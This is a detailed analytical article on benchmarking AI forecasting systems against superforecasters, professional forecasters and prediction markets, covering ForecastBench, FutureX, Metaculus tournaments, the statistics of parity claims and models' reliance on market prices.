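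The first two forecasts put parity about four months too late, though the actual date was well within their intervals. The March forecast put it eight to ten months too late. However, the forecasts and the July announcement defined parity differently. The trend line gives the date when the best models' scores should equal the superforecasters', while the July test checked only whether the remaining gap could be due to chance. A system that is still slightly behind can pass that test, so parity would probably arrive earlier by the July definition. The October warning also proved relevant, since the systems that caught up mostly used search tools and combined forecasts.

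### Good Judgment's objections

Eight days after the announcement, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argued that the institute was comparing improving AI models with a two-year-old measurement of human performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but several of its objections are sound.

The most serious problem is the age of the panel. The institute's announcement also lists it as a caveat, and says that the statistical extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. On dataset questions, the comparison relies on a chain of intermediate models. On market questions it relies on the market price, so it assumes that markets in 2026 are as accurate as they were in 2024. If markets have become more accurate, beating them by 0.022 is harder now and the comparison underrates Cassi's system, but if they have become less accurate, it overrates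 the system.

Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", with little chance to update their forecasts. "Largely alone" is an exaggeration, because there was a group stage, although its few days of discussion were much less than Good Judgment's superforecasters normally have. In an April article, Good Judgment added that even its smallest projects use at least 16 people per question, twice the panel's average. It is right about the lack of updating, but the models didn't update either, since each system enters one forecast per question and date in a round. ForecastBench therefore doesn't test updating, which superforecasters are good at, but this doesn't put them at a direct disadvantage.

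The dataset templates are public and stay the same from round to round, so developers can study them and build tools for them, whereas the panel first saw them in July 2024. Dataset questions make up half the overall score. Good Judgment doubts that they measure the right skill, since nobody would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city. It makes a similar complaint about market questions such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, which a sports database helps to answer. It also points out that some models copied the market prices they were shown.

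A reader of the October post by Bastani and colleagues objected that comparing one model with the median of a crowd is unfair to the model. This objection is weaker for the 2026 entries, which themselves average several forecasts. But eight forecasts from the same model probably share many of the same errors, so averaging them helps less than averaging forecasts from eight people.

Evidence from outside ForecastBench makes rough parity more believable. Each season, Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters on the same questions, which avoids both the old panel and the extrapolation. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but in August 2026 he judged that AI forecasters were now close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, de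 Neufville, 2026). He works with an AI forecasting company, so he also has an interest in the matter.

For autumn 2026, the institute has announced a new superforecaster round, new dataset questions, and questions that ask for a range of values. These changes would address the age of the panel's forecasts and, at least for a while, the familiarity of the question templates. Good Judgment expects that another one-off round would also go out of date, and would prefer a continuing competition with updates and with questions from real decision-makers.

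The institute does not appear to have published results from the new round by early December. On November 19, after speaking to people at the institute, Alexander (2026) still cited the July announcement in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* for the claim that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters. The leaderboard changes nightly. In Dominus's August 11 snapshot, Cassi's system had a Brier Index of 76.6 on market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters.

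### FutureX scores answers instead of probabilities

FutureX, another live benchmark, takes most of its questions from ordinary websites. Zeng, Liu and colleagues describe it in *FutureX* (2026) as the largest and most diverse live benchmark for predicting the future. An earlier version of the paper, *FutureX* (2025), explains how software and human reviewers narrowed 2,008 websites to 195, including stock exchanges, music charts and a Chinese car review site. Templates for these sites produce 498 open-ended questions a week. The benchmark adds a small number of questions from prediction markets. In one week of July 2025, the researchers cut these from 193 to 36, mainly by dropping yes-or-no questions, because random guessing gets half of those right.

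Each question belongs to one of four levels, and the harder levels count for more in the overall score.

| Level | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1: a few options | Will the price of Ethereum go up or down on August 20? | 10% |
| 2: many options | Who will win the Tour de France's King of the Mountains jersey? | 20% |
| 3: open-ended, slow to change | Which films will be in the top ten on a Chinese ticketing site? | 30% |
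| 4: open-ended, volatile | How much will investors buy through the Shanghai–Hong Kong Stock Connect that day? | 40% |

A level 1 answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Level 2 questions can have several right answers, and the score falls for both missing and wrong choices. For a ranking, an exact match earns 1, and anything else earns 0.8 times the share of correct items. A numerical answer earns

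score = 1 − (error/σ)², or 0 if that is negative,

where σ is the standard deviation of the quantity over the past seven days. If σ is 4 billion yuan, an error of 2 billion earns 0.75 and an error of 4 billion earns nothing.

FutureX can't test calibration because none of these scores uses a probability. The scores measure how often systems find the right answer or come close. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), which is about probability forecasts, entered a system in three weekly FutureX rounds in September 2026. Its main comparison used only levels 1 and 2, which make up 30% of the official score.

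The first results covered 25 models and 1,272 questions from July 20 to August 3, 2025. Grok 4 ranked highest overall. Models without web search did well on levels 1 and 2, sometimes better than systems that could search. Even the strongest models often scored zero on level 4 questions.

In later rounds, scores depended heavily on the software around the model. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) presents Milkyway, an agent that competed in a March 2026 round. Milkyway and another agent, Flash-Searcher, both run on GPT-5.4, but Wizwand's *Future Prediction on FUTUREX March 2026 Week 3 slice* lists Milkyway at 60.9 out of 100 and Flash-Searcher at 45.3. On June 17, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University led the official ranking for the previous eight weeks. It also runs on GPT-5.4. Several copies of the model research a question from different angles,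 and another copy combines their reports.

### The cost of waiting for outcomes

Cassi's system first appeared above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions on June 29, 2026. The entry's name is dated May 10, so the system had made the first forecasts behind that result 50 days earlier. Similarly, GPT-4.5 was already eight months old when Bastani and colleagues named it the best model in October 2025. GPT-5 had entered at the end of August but had not yet completed the 50-day wait.

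Shorter waits make the rankings less reliable. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind entries were ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, and some commentators took this as evidence that AI had caught up. Good Judgment found that only one of the four was still ahead by mid-April.

The panel's ten-year forecasts from 2024 will not resolve until 2034, but the grant that Karger and colleagues acknowledge covers the benchmark until at least mid-2027. For now, the scores mostly measure how well people and models forecast events weeks or months away. If a system is well calibrated over a month but badly overconfident over five years, its overconfidence does not yet affect its rank.

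FutureX includes only questions about events in the coming week. Its designers considered a longer window, which would allow more varied questions but delay the results, and a shorter one, which would make daily scores more random. They also see a benefit in delaying results, because developers can't tune their systems to scores they haven't received. Developers who submit forecasts get their results about two weeks later.

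A live round also can't be repeated, so a model that fails to answer on the day permanently misses those questions. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* left three systems out of its ForecastBench results because they would have made their forecasts after the deadline, when a web search might have found the outcomes.

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), also from the Shanghai team, uses a backtest to avoid these delays. Agents search today's web for answers to old FutureX questions while another model removes pages that contain later information. On 61 questions, five models scored between 48 and 69 without this filter and between 23 and 35 with it, so most of the models had been finding many of the answers online. Scores with the filter correlated strongly with scores in the live rounds.

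However, the filter is given the correct answer so that it can recognize pages that reveal it. Chai and colleagues acknowledge that it can therefore remove a legitimate earlier article that strongly hinted at the outcome. A forecaster in the live round could have read that article, so the backtest may be harder than the live round on questions where good research would have helped.

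## Tournaments in which models and professional forecasters answer the same questions

If people and models answer the same questions at the same time, the tester can compare them directly, without the adjustments that ForecastBench needs. The main tournament of this kind is Metaculus's FutureEval, originally called AI Benchmarking. Its best bots have nearly caught up with professionals, but each season has only about 100 shared questions.

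### How FutureEval works

In spring 2026, Metaculus ran the tournament with 173 bots. Metaculus ran some of the bots itself, giving one fixed prompt to different models, and companies, students and hobbyists entered the rest. A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed 90 minutes later. Ten professional forecasters also answered 99 of the 297 scored questions. Metaculus chose those 99 more or less at random from each week's list. It picks the professionals for their forecasting records on its platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

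The professionals had three days to forecast each question, and the bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of that period. Only the forecasts in effect at the end counted. This slightly favored the bots, because a professional who forecast on the first day and didn't update was relying on older news.

Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Otherwise a bot could copy the professionals' median and score exactly zero against them, the same score as a bot that forecast equally well without copying. Both bots and professionals can still look up betting prices for the same events.

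The main comparison is between a team of bots and a team of professionals. The bot team is the ten bots with the highest total scores on questions the professionals did not answer, because picking them by their scores on the shared questions would reward luck. Judging by how much the leading bots' scores vary, the ten luckiest of 173 equally skilled bots would score about seven points above average on 99 questions.

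For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. For a multiple-choice question, Metaculus takes the median for each option and rescales the medians to add up to 100%. For a numeric question, such as the average US gasoline price in April, each member submits a probability curve over the possible values, and the team's curve is the average of its members' curves. Metaculus then computes the bot team's head-to-head score, which is negative when the professionals did better.

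### The scores by season

The last column of the table converts each average score into the probability that the bots would typically have given to an outcome the professionals put at 60%.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 54% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 55% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50% |
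| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 60% |

(The summer interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports.)

The bots appeared to fall further behind in 2025, although the models were improving. Metaculus gives two explanations in its report on the second quarter of that year. First, the 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions, and bots struggled with the multiple-choice and numeric questions added later. On yes-or-no questions alone, the bots' score that quarter was −14.8. Second, the professionals had practiced working together. Those Metaculus asked said that learning to work as a team and borrowing each other's methods had helped them more than AI tools had.

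Metaculus ran one of its own bots on GPT-4o in every season, with small changes to its prompt and news source. It came 4th of 55 in the first season, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. Rankings depend on who enters, but a fall this steep suggests that the other bots were getting better. The professionals may also have improved.

The jump between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is too large to explain by luck, since the two intervals are far apart. Better models explain only part of it. OpenAI's o3 was the best model in Q2 2025, when a simple bot built on it came second of 96. In spring 2026, o3 still came fourth among the 65 bots that used Metaculus's standard prompt, almost level with GPT-5.2. But the best of those 65, which used GPT-5.1, came only 18th in the full tournament.

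The bots above it mostly had more elaborate software for research and for combining forecasts. Metaculus's *FutureEval* overview estimates that good software helps a strong model about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Newer models probably helped too, since nine of the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered a survey had used GPT-5.4. The survey was too small to separate the two effects.

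### Why "not significantly different" does not mean "equal"

Metaculus warns readers not to treat the spring result as a tie. As with ForecastBench's parity finding, the sample may be too small to reveal a real difference. The spring interval means that when the professionals gave an outcome 60%, the bots' typical forecast could have been anywhere from 57% to 61%. This rules out a gap as large as the one in Q2 2025, but either side could still be somewhat better.

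The summer season provides weaker evidence of equality than the spring one, even though its gap was smaller, at 0.26 points with a p-value of 0.935. Those figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring. If the professionals' true advantage had been five points, a test this imprecise would have detected it only about one time in three.

The spring figures also show how many questions a precise comparison would need. The interval extends 3.62 points either side of the average. With 99 questions, the standard error is 3.62/1.98 = 1.83, so the standard deviation of the score on a single question is 1.83 × √99, or about 18.2 points. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus one point would take

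n = (1.96 × 18.2 / 1)² ≈ 1,300 questions.

Collecting 1,300 shared questions would take more than four years at 100 a season and three seasons a year, and developers would have replaced the bots several times by then. Even 1,300 may be too few. If the summer comparison also had about 100 questions, its scores had a standard deviation of around 32 points, and with that much variation the same precision would require nearly 4,000 questions.

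The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, but one unexpected event in a war or at a central bank can affect several questions at once. If the questions come in groups of five, and scores within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the number of questions required rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, from 1,300 to about 2,300. Metaculus gives less weight to related questions in the bots' own tournament, but it gives every shared question full weight.

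To show that two teams are practically equal, the tester has to decide in advance the largest gap that would be unimportant. If Metaculus had chosen five points in either direction, only the spring interval would have fitted inside that range, and only narrowly. Combining the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives −1.0 with an interval of about −4.1 to 2.1. So the professionals may be slightly ahead, but probably by no more than about four points.

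### Many small wins against a few large ones

The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions but finished only slightly ahead, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This can happen when one team is more confident than the other. Suppose the professionals give each of a series of events a 5% chance and the bots give each 10%. The bots lose 5.4 points to the professionals each time an event doesn't happen and gain 69 each time one does. If 7% of the events happen, the professionals win 93% of the questions, but the average scores are almost equal.

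A single unexpected event can therefore determine which group scores higher in a season. If the professionals give an event a 2% chance, the bots give it 10%, and it happens, the bots gain 161 points. Over 99 questions, that raises their average by 1.6 points, more than the whole gap in spring.

These results do not show which team was better calibrated. The head-to-head score combines calibration with discrimination, and only 63 of the shared questions had yes-or-no answers. That is too few to reliably detect a ten-point calibration gap, and the two teams' gaps are probably smaller, which makes comparing them even harder.

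### Results by type of question

The bots improved on every type of question between Q2 2025 and spring 2026.

| Type of question | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.5 |

Metaculus advises against relying much on these differences. The spring figure for multiple choice comes from only nine questions, and the bots' lead on numeric questions could easily be due to chance.

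The way people and bots enter numeric forecasts may also affect their scores. Bots submit their probability curves as data, while people shape theirs on a screen. On a question about how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, only whole numbers are possible. A bot can put a narrow spike on each whole number and nothing in between, which raises its score without improving its estimate of deliveries. Metaculus calls a curve of this shape a "porcupine distribution". When it notices such a question, it changes the format so that everyone forecasts whole numbers.

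### Individual rankings

Individually, the professionals have kept a clearer lead. In Q2 2025, all ten ranked above every bot on the shared questions. In spring 2026, they took nine of the top ten places, and two bots finished slightly ahead of the tenth professional. In summer, Wilson reports, they took the top four places but only six of the top ten.

Luck should favor the bots in such a ranking, because there were 173 of them in spring and 274 in summer, and the more entrants there are, the better the luckiest will do. But the ranking uses total scores, which penalize bots that miss questions through technical failures or late entry. In spring, the bot Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 shared questions and came 15th, but it would have come fifth by average score.

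### What pooling does for each team

Bots and professionals were much closer in team scores than in individual rankings because pooling forecasts helped the bots more. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

By a rough calculation, combining forecasts helped the bots more than the professionals. The leading bot, GreeneiBot2, had an average peer score of 20.5 on the shared questions. The professionals' team beat it by 4.5 points, so it would have scored about 25. The ten professionals averaged 22.6 individually, so taking the median gained them only two or three points. The bot team was 1.25 points behind the professionals' team and would have scored about 24, roughly six points above the average of 18 for the six of its members that made the top 20 of the combined ranking.

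The likely reason is that the professionals could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in comments. They had already corrected some of their errors by the time Metaculus took the median, and they probably shared the ones that remained. The bots worked separately, so more of their errors canceled. The bot team's score therefore overstates how well a single bot would do, and the −4.5 is a better guide. A professional working alone would also do worse than the professional team's score suggests, with no colleagues to consult.

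Pooling can also put the bots at a disadvantage. Suppose one bot finds a document that nearly settles a question and forecasts 97%, while the other nine forecast 60%. The median is 60%. A professional who found the same document could post it in the comments, and the others would raise their forecasts. The bots can't share documents this way, so the median may not reflect what one of them found. The Good Judgment Project moved its pooled forecasts further from 50% to make up for this, but Metaculus doesn't do so for either team.

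Larger teams of bots don't necessarily score better. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots in summer 2026, the score against the professionals fell from −0.26 to −12.08, and every team of 30 or more did worse than the top ten. In the spring results, scores differed little between teams of two to ten and also declined for larger teams.

A median can't correct a mistake that most of the bots make. If ten strong bots give 10% to an event that doesn't happen and 264 weaker ones give it about 20%, the median will be close to 20%. At 20%, it scores 11.8 points lower on that question than the strong bots' forecast. Many weak bots probably use similar models and read similar news summaries, so adding more of them repeats their errors instead of canceling them.

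The professional forecasters in FutureEval can use AI tools for research, and de Neufville writes that top human forecasters already do. FutureEval therefore compares bots working alone with people who may have AI assistance. That is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to keep people involved, but it probably understates how far bots have overtaken people who work without AI.

### The Metaculus Cup

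The most widely reported success for AI forecasters came in a different contest, the Metaculus Cup. For the cup, Metaculus (2026) issues a batch of topical questions each week to anyone who wants to forecast, with $5,000 in prizes. Bots may enter but can't win prizes. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the summer edition, the first time an AI had won.

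Bots rose quickly in the Cup's rankings. According to a press article reposted by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours, *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), the best bot came 25th in the Cup that ended in June 2025. In the next Cup, a system from Mantic came eighth out of 549, making it the first bot to reach the top ten. Preseen, the company de Neufville works with, came third in spring 2026.

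In the same article, Ben Wilson of Metaculus advises caution about Mantic's result because the contest had only 60 questions and most contestants were amateurs. With so few questions, the order at the top is unreliable. On August 20, 2026, a bot called laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points, a human was second with 621, and the bot in fifth place had 533. Over fifty or sixty questions, those gaps average less than one point per question between first and second, and two or three between first and fifth. In the spring FutureEval tournament, the leading bots' average scores had 95% intervals about 8.5 points wide after 297 questions. With fifty or sixty questions, similar intervals would be around 20 points wide.

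A high rank among hundreds of entrants can also be less impressive than it looks, because total scores depend on how many questions a contestant answers, and many people answer only a few. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* gives the rankings of Metaculus's own simple bots in three Cups. In spring 2026, one bot came 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%. But it was also 33rd among the 54 contestants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. In summer 2025, another bot came 37th of 551 overall and 37th of 51 among the regular participants.

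Another weakness of the Cup is that the winner of a large field has usually had some luck. FutureEval avoids much of this problem by choosing the bot team on one set of questions and testing it on another. It also guarantees strong human opponents, whereas the Cup depends on who enters. Even de Neufville describes the Cup results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests.

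The Cup shows that the best bots can compete with the strongest people who enter an open contest. Alexander also cites it as evidence that AI has caught up with top human forecasters, but over the same summer four professionals ranked above every bot in FutureEval, and the ten-bot team finished level with the professional team to within a margin of about six points.

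## Prediction market prices as the standard of comparison

A season of FutureEval includes about 100 questions with professional forecasts. Prediction markets offer prices on thousands of open questions at any time, free of charge. Many of those prices come from traders who lose money when they are wrong. A tester can so compare a model with the market far more often than with a panel of experts. But the prices may be inaccurate, and the model may have had access to them.

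### How accurate the prices are

Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University checked forecasts for about a million resolved questions and contracts. Their study first appeared as the preprint *The knowability of the future* and was published in PNAS in October 2026. The forecasts came from Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet real money; Manifold, where they bet play money; and Metaculus, which has no trading and combines its users' stated probabilities. They covered twelve subject areas and periods from hours to years. Events given a 30% probability happened about 30% of the time, and the match was similar at other probabilities. Tabarrok (2026) praised this accuracy in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

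A Russian-language account of the study, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), reports that the forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. They became more accurate after that mainly because traders got better at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Forecasts were consistently too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections.

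Governments and companies most want forecasts on those subjects, but correcting biases of this kind gives a model only a small advantage. Suppose that prices on conflict questions are always five percentage points too high. A model that forecasts five points below each price, knowing nothing about any particular conflict, improves on the market's expected Brier score by 0.05², or 0.0025. To gain 0.02 this way, it would need every price to be about 14 points too high. A model that beats the market by that much probably has information that the price doesn't reflect.

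Individual misses are weak evidence of bias. Just before the US midterms, the Wall Street Journal wrote of "big surprises" in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin, as quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026). But an 80% favorite should lose one time in five, so anyone who looks for surprises after the event will find some. A million forecasts are much better evidence, although they are not a million independent tests, because a single election result can settle ten contracts, one for each candidate.

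Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, argues that calibration is a poor standard for a market because useless prices can be perfectly calibrated. Decker compared Brier scores instead and found that the markets consistently beat every other kind of forecast tested except sports betting odds, which are also market prices.

Decker also found that heavily traded markets were not generally more accurate. This raises some doubt about using only questions with active trading, as ForecastBench does. But popular markets may concern events that are harder to predict. To get around that, Decker looked at what happened when traders put their winnings from one market into others. The extra money didn't move prices in the short run, so it didn't make them more accurate.

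Tomorrow's temperature is a demanding test for a market, because public weather forecasts are already very good. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, studied five years of Kalshi contracts on seven US cities. Each contract covers a temperature range, such as "82–83°F", so the prices give a probability for each range. In six of the cities, the market beat the most accurate single public forecast. Over all seven, its typical error was about 10% smaller than that forecast's by the end of the first hour of trading. Traders can combine all the public forecasts, which probably explains part of this lead. Still, the official forecast moved four times as far towards the market between updates as the market moved towards the forecast.

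Prediction market prices are hard to beat, but forecasts can be more accurate. In the IARPA tournaments, Mellers and colleagues found that the best methods of asking people for probabilities and combining their answers often matched or beat prediction markets. Prices are less reliable as probabilities when the outcome is years away. If interest rates are 4%, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in two years is worth only about 92 cents today, unless the exchange pays interest on it.

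### Matching the market by repeating it

ForecastBench's tournament prompts include a ten-day-old market price. According to Good Judgment, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in a post that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

A correlation of 0.994 means that GPT-4.5's forecasts were very close to a straight-line function of the market prices. If the prices had a standard deviation of 35 points, which is plausible when many are near 0% or 100%, the forecasts would typically have differed from that line by only about four points. The correlation alone doesn't show that the forecasts equaled the prices, since a forecaster who halved every price would have a correlation of 1.

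ForecastBench's own baseline models provide a better test, because the institute ran them on identical questions with and without the price. Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs of forecasts from 30 runs. Including the price improved 29 of the 30 runs, by a median of 15.7 points on the Brier Index. With the price, the median index rose from 51.5, barely better than always forecasting 50%, to 68.1.

The models would have done better still by submitting the price unchanged. Dominus worked out the score for doing that. Under ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment, someone who submits the market price on the day forecasts are due gets the market's average squared error over all questions, which was 0.076935 in August 2026. On the Brier Index this is

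100 × (1 − √0.076935) = 72.3.

The price in the prompt is ten days older and therefore less accurate. On 3,175 resolved questions where Dominus had both prices, the older one had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. Adding the difference of 0.0076 gives the score for copying the price in the prompt:

100 × (1 − √0.084529) = 70.9.

| Forecast on market questions | Adjusted Brier score | Brier Index |
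|---|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price | 0.235 | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the price | 0.102 | 68.1 |
| Price from the prompt, copied | 0.085 | 70.9 |
| Price on the due date, copied | 0.077 | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 0.060 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 0.055 | 76.6 |

When given the market price, the baseline models scored about 0.017 worse than the price itself. A forecaster would score that much worse by moving every price 13 points in a random direction. The baseline models had simple prompts and no search tools, so the result may not apply to the stronger systems that outside developers enter. But 204 of the 273 systems on the August leaderboard (75%) also scored no better than 70.9.

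Like other index values, the copying score changes with the pool of resolved questions. In April, copying the due-date price would have scored 76.3. The score also depends on the assumption that the copier answered a typical mix of questions.

### How many entries beat the price

Dominus also tested whether chance could explain each entry's difference from the market, using the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. For each entry, Dominus resampled the questions at random 2,000 times to measure how much the average score varied. With 527 entries, some will look significantly better or worse by luck, so Dominus applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better.

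Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price in their prompts, but the test compared them with the due-date price, which ForecastBench uses for its adjusted scores and which is ten days more recent. An entry that copied the price in its prompt would score 0.0076 worse on average than this standard, and with enough questions the difference would be statistically significant. Some of the 442 may therefore be accurate copies of the prompt price rather than bad forecasts.

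The finding that nobody did significantly better is also weaker than it sounds. To pass the correction alone, an entry would need a p-value below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001. The smallest p-value that 2,000 redrawings can produce is 0.0005, so no entry could have passed alone, however good its forecasts were.

Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the market. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market. If none had a real advantage, about two would still look significantly better by chance, which matches the number that did.

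Dominus argues that the uncorrected figures are still worth reading because other people had singled out these two forecasters before the analysis. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, whose panel was ForecastBench's human standard from the start, but a poor one for Cassi's system. The institute drew attention to that system because it was already ahead on market questions, and most of Dominus's data on it must come from the same questions. A system singled out for its lead may have been ahead by luck, and counting the same results again can't rule that out.

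### What a resemblance to the price can't reveal

Dominus counted a forecast as "copied" if it fell within half a percentage point of a market price. Among the top 30 entries, one anonymous system had 67% of its forecasts that close, and several others had more than 40%. Some of these matches may not be copying, because many of the market questions are nearly settled in advance. On a question with a price of 1%, a good forecaster who has never seen the price could easily forecast 1% too.

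A forecast may match the market price exactly because the system repeated the price given in its prompt, looked up a newer one on the web, or read the same news as the traders. Outside developers don't publish their prompts, so nobody else can tell which. Dominus therefore claims that the forecasts resemble the prices but draws no conclusion about how the systems made them.

A system that looks up newer prices can also appear to have skill. A system with web access could find the due-date price on the day, although Dominus calls that price's score of 72.3 unreachable by copying because no prompt contained the price. On the August leaderboard, 35 systems scored between the two copying scores, and copying a fresher price would be enough to put them there. A system might even beat the due-date price by copying from another market. If a question came from Manifold, for example, Polymarket might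 have a more accurate price for the same event.

The superforecasters also saw a market price with each of their 90 market questions, and some of their written explanations refer to it. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Using the price is sensible for anyone who wants the best possible forecast, and Cassi's system does so openly. But if a model has seen the price, a score near the market's is not evidence that the model could forecast as well without seeing it.

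### Withholding the price

One remedy is to leave the price out of the prompt, which works for a model without tools. ForecastBench has done this on its baseline leaderboard, which the institute told Dominus it plans to retire. A model that can search the web will often find the price anyway, either on the exchange's website or in a news article that quotes it.

Prophet Arena, a live benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), gives testers more control over what the models see. It collects events from active prediction markets, sets several forecasting times before each event resolves, and gives every model the same package of information. If one model does better than another, it must have made better use of that information. The search component is separate, so a tester can replace it without changing anything else. A tester could also add or remove the market price and repeat the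 forecast, as ForecastBench did with its baseline models. However, models may still see the price in articles included in the package.

Forecasting several times per event also lets a tester compare each forecast with the price at the same moment. The timing matters because, in ForecastBench's figures, ten days changed the market's Brier score by 0.0076, about a third of Cassi's lead over the market.

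The dataset contains 1,367 resolved events with 72,136 markets, or about 53 markets per event. Because one outcome can settle dozens of markets, the number of events is closer to the effective sample size.

### Edge and profit on the same bet

A tester who can't hide the market price from the model can score only how much the model improves on it. The model's edge on a question is the market's Brier score minus the model's, so a model that copies the price scores zero. Suppose the price is 0.60, the model's forecast is 0.70, and the true probability is also 0.70. The market's expected Brier score is 0.22 and the model's is 0.21, so the expected edge is 0.01. Luck has a much larger effect on any one question, because the edge is 0.07 if the event happens and −0.13 if it doesn't. A tester would need about 340 independent questions like this one for an average edge of 0.01 to be two standard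 errors above zero.

Trading profit is the other common measure. The model buys a contract for $0.60. It gains $0.40 if the event happens and loses the $0.60 if it doesn't, so its expected profit is

0.7 × 0.40 − 0.3 × 0.60 = $0.10.

Profit reaches two standard errors after only about 84 such bets because it is an easier test to pass. A buyer at $0.60 makes money on average if the true probability is above 60%, whereas a forecast of 70% beats a price of $0.60 on the expected Brier score only if the true probability is above 65%, the midpoint between them. The table shows the expected results for a model that forecasts 70% when the price is $0.60.

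| True probability | Profit per contract | Brier edge | Head-to-head points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0.00 | −0.010 | −2.3 |
| 63% | +$0.03 | −0.004 | −0.9 |
| 70% | +$0.10 | +0.010 | +2.2 |
| 80% | +$0.20 | +0.030 | +6.6 |

If the true probability is 63%, the model makes money even though its forecast is less accurate than the price. It would make the same profit if its forecast were 99%. A fixed bet tests only whether the model is on the right side of the price, so profits from fixed bets can't show that a model is well calibrated.

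Profit becomes a test of the probabilities themselves if the size of the bet depends on them. Under the Kelly rule, a standard formula for making money grow as fast as possible in the long run, a trader who believes 70% at a price of 0.60 stakes

(0.70 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 25%

of their money. A win multiplies the money by 0.7/0.6 and a loss by 0.3/0.4. These are the ratios of the model's probability to the market's for the actual outcome, so the logarithm of the trader's wealth rises and falls with the head-to-head score that Metaculus uses. At a true probability of 63%, this trader slowly loses money, and one who said 99% would lose it very fast.

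Trading returns also depend on factors unrelated to calibration. If fees and the gap between buying and selling prices cost two cents, the expected profit of ten cents falls to eight. A large buy order pushes the price up before it is filled. A model that chooses its markets can earn a good return from a few mispriced contracts without forecasting the rest. Any comparison with prices also assumes that nobody has manipulated them.

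A model with a negative edge can still improve forecasts when it is combined with the market price. Suppose that the price is typically 10 points from the true probability, the model is typically 14 points from it, and their errors are unrelated. The model's Brier score is then 0.01 worse than the market's. But a mixture of two thirds price and one third model would typically be only about 8 points off, and its Brier score would be 0.003 better than the market's. A tester who reports only the edge would miss this improvement. A model that copies the price can't provide it, because it makes the same errors as the market.

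### The Financial Times test on Federal Reserve decisions

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions from an AI system, the market and superforecasters. It used a backtest starting in November 2024, with controls on the information available to the AI. According to a summary by Good Judgment, an interested party, the AI matched the market, and the newspaper concluded that the AI could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

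The AI's written explanations suggest why it and the market scored about the same. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that turns futures prices into probabilities, as its starting points. A system that starts from the market price and adjusts it slightly will score close to the market, whether or not it can forecast the Federal Reserve's decisions on its own. The comparison was circular here even though nobody had put a market price in the prompt.

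Forecasters also have little room to beat the market on interest rate decisions. *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports a study in which Kalshi did better than professional forecasters. A perfect record presumably means that the favorite won each time, which suggests that traders usually know what the Fed will decide, though it doesn't show that the probabilities were right.

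Good Judgment says that superforecasters have nevertheless consistently beaten the market. Its example is the September 2025 rate decision, when superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI was below 90% before it moved closer to the others. Because the cut happened, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0, where lower is better. A market forecast of 92% would have scored 0.0064, and an AI forecast of 88% would have scored 0.0144. But one meeting isn't enough evidence that 100% was the better forecast.

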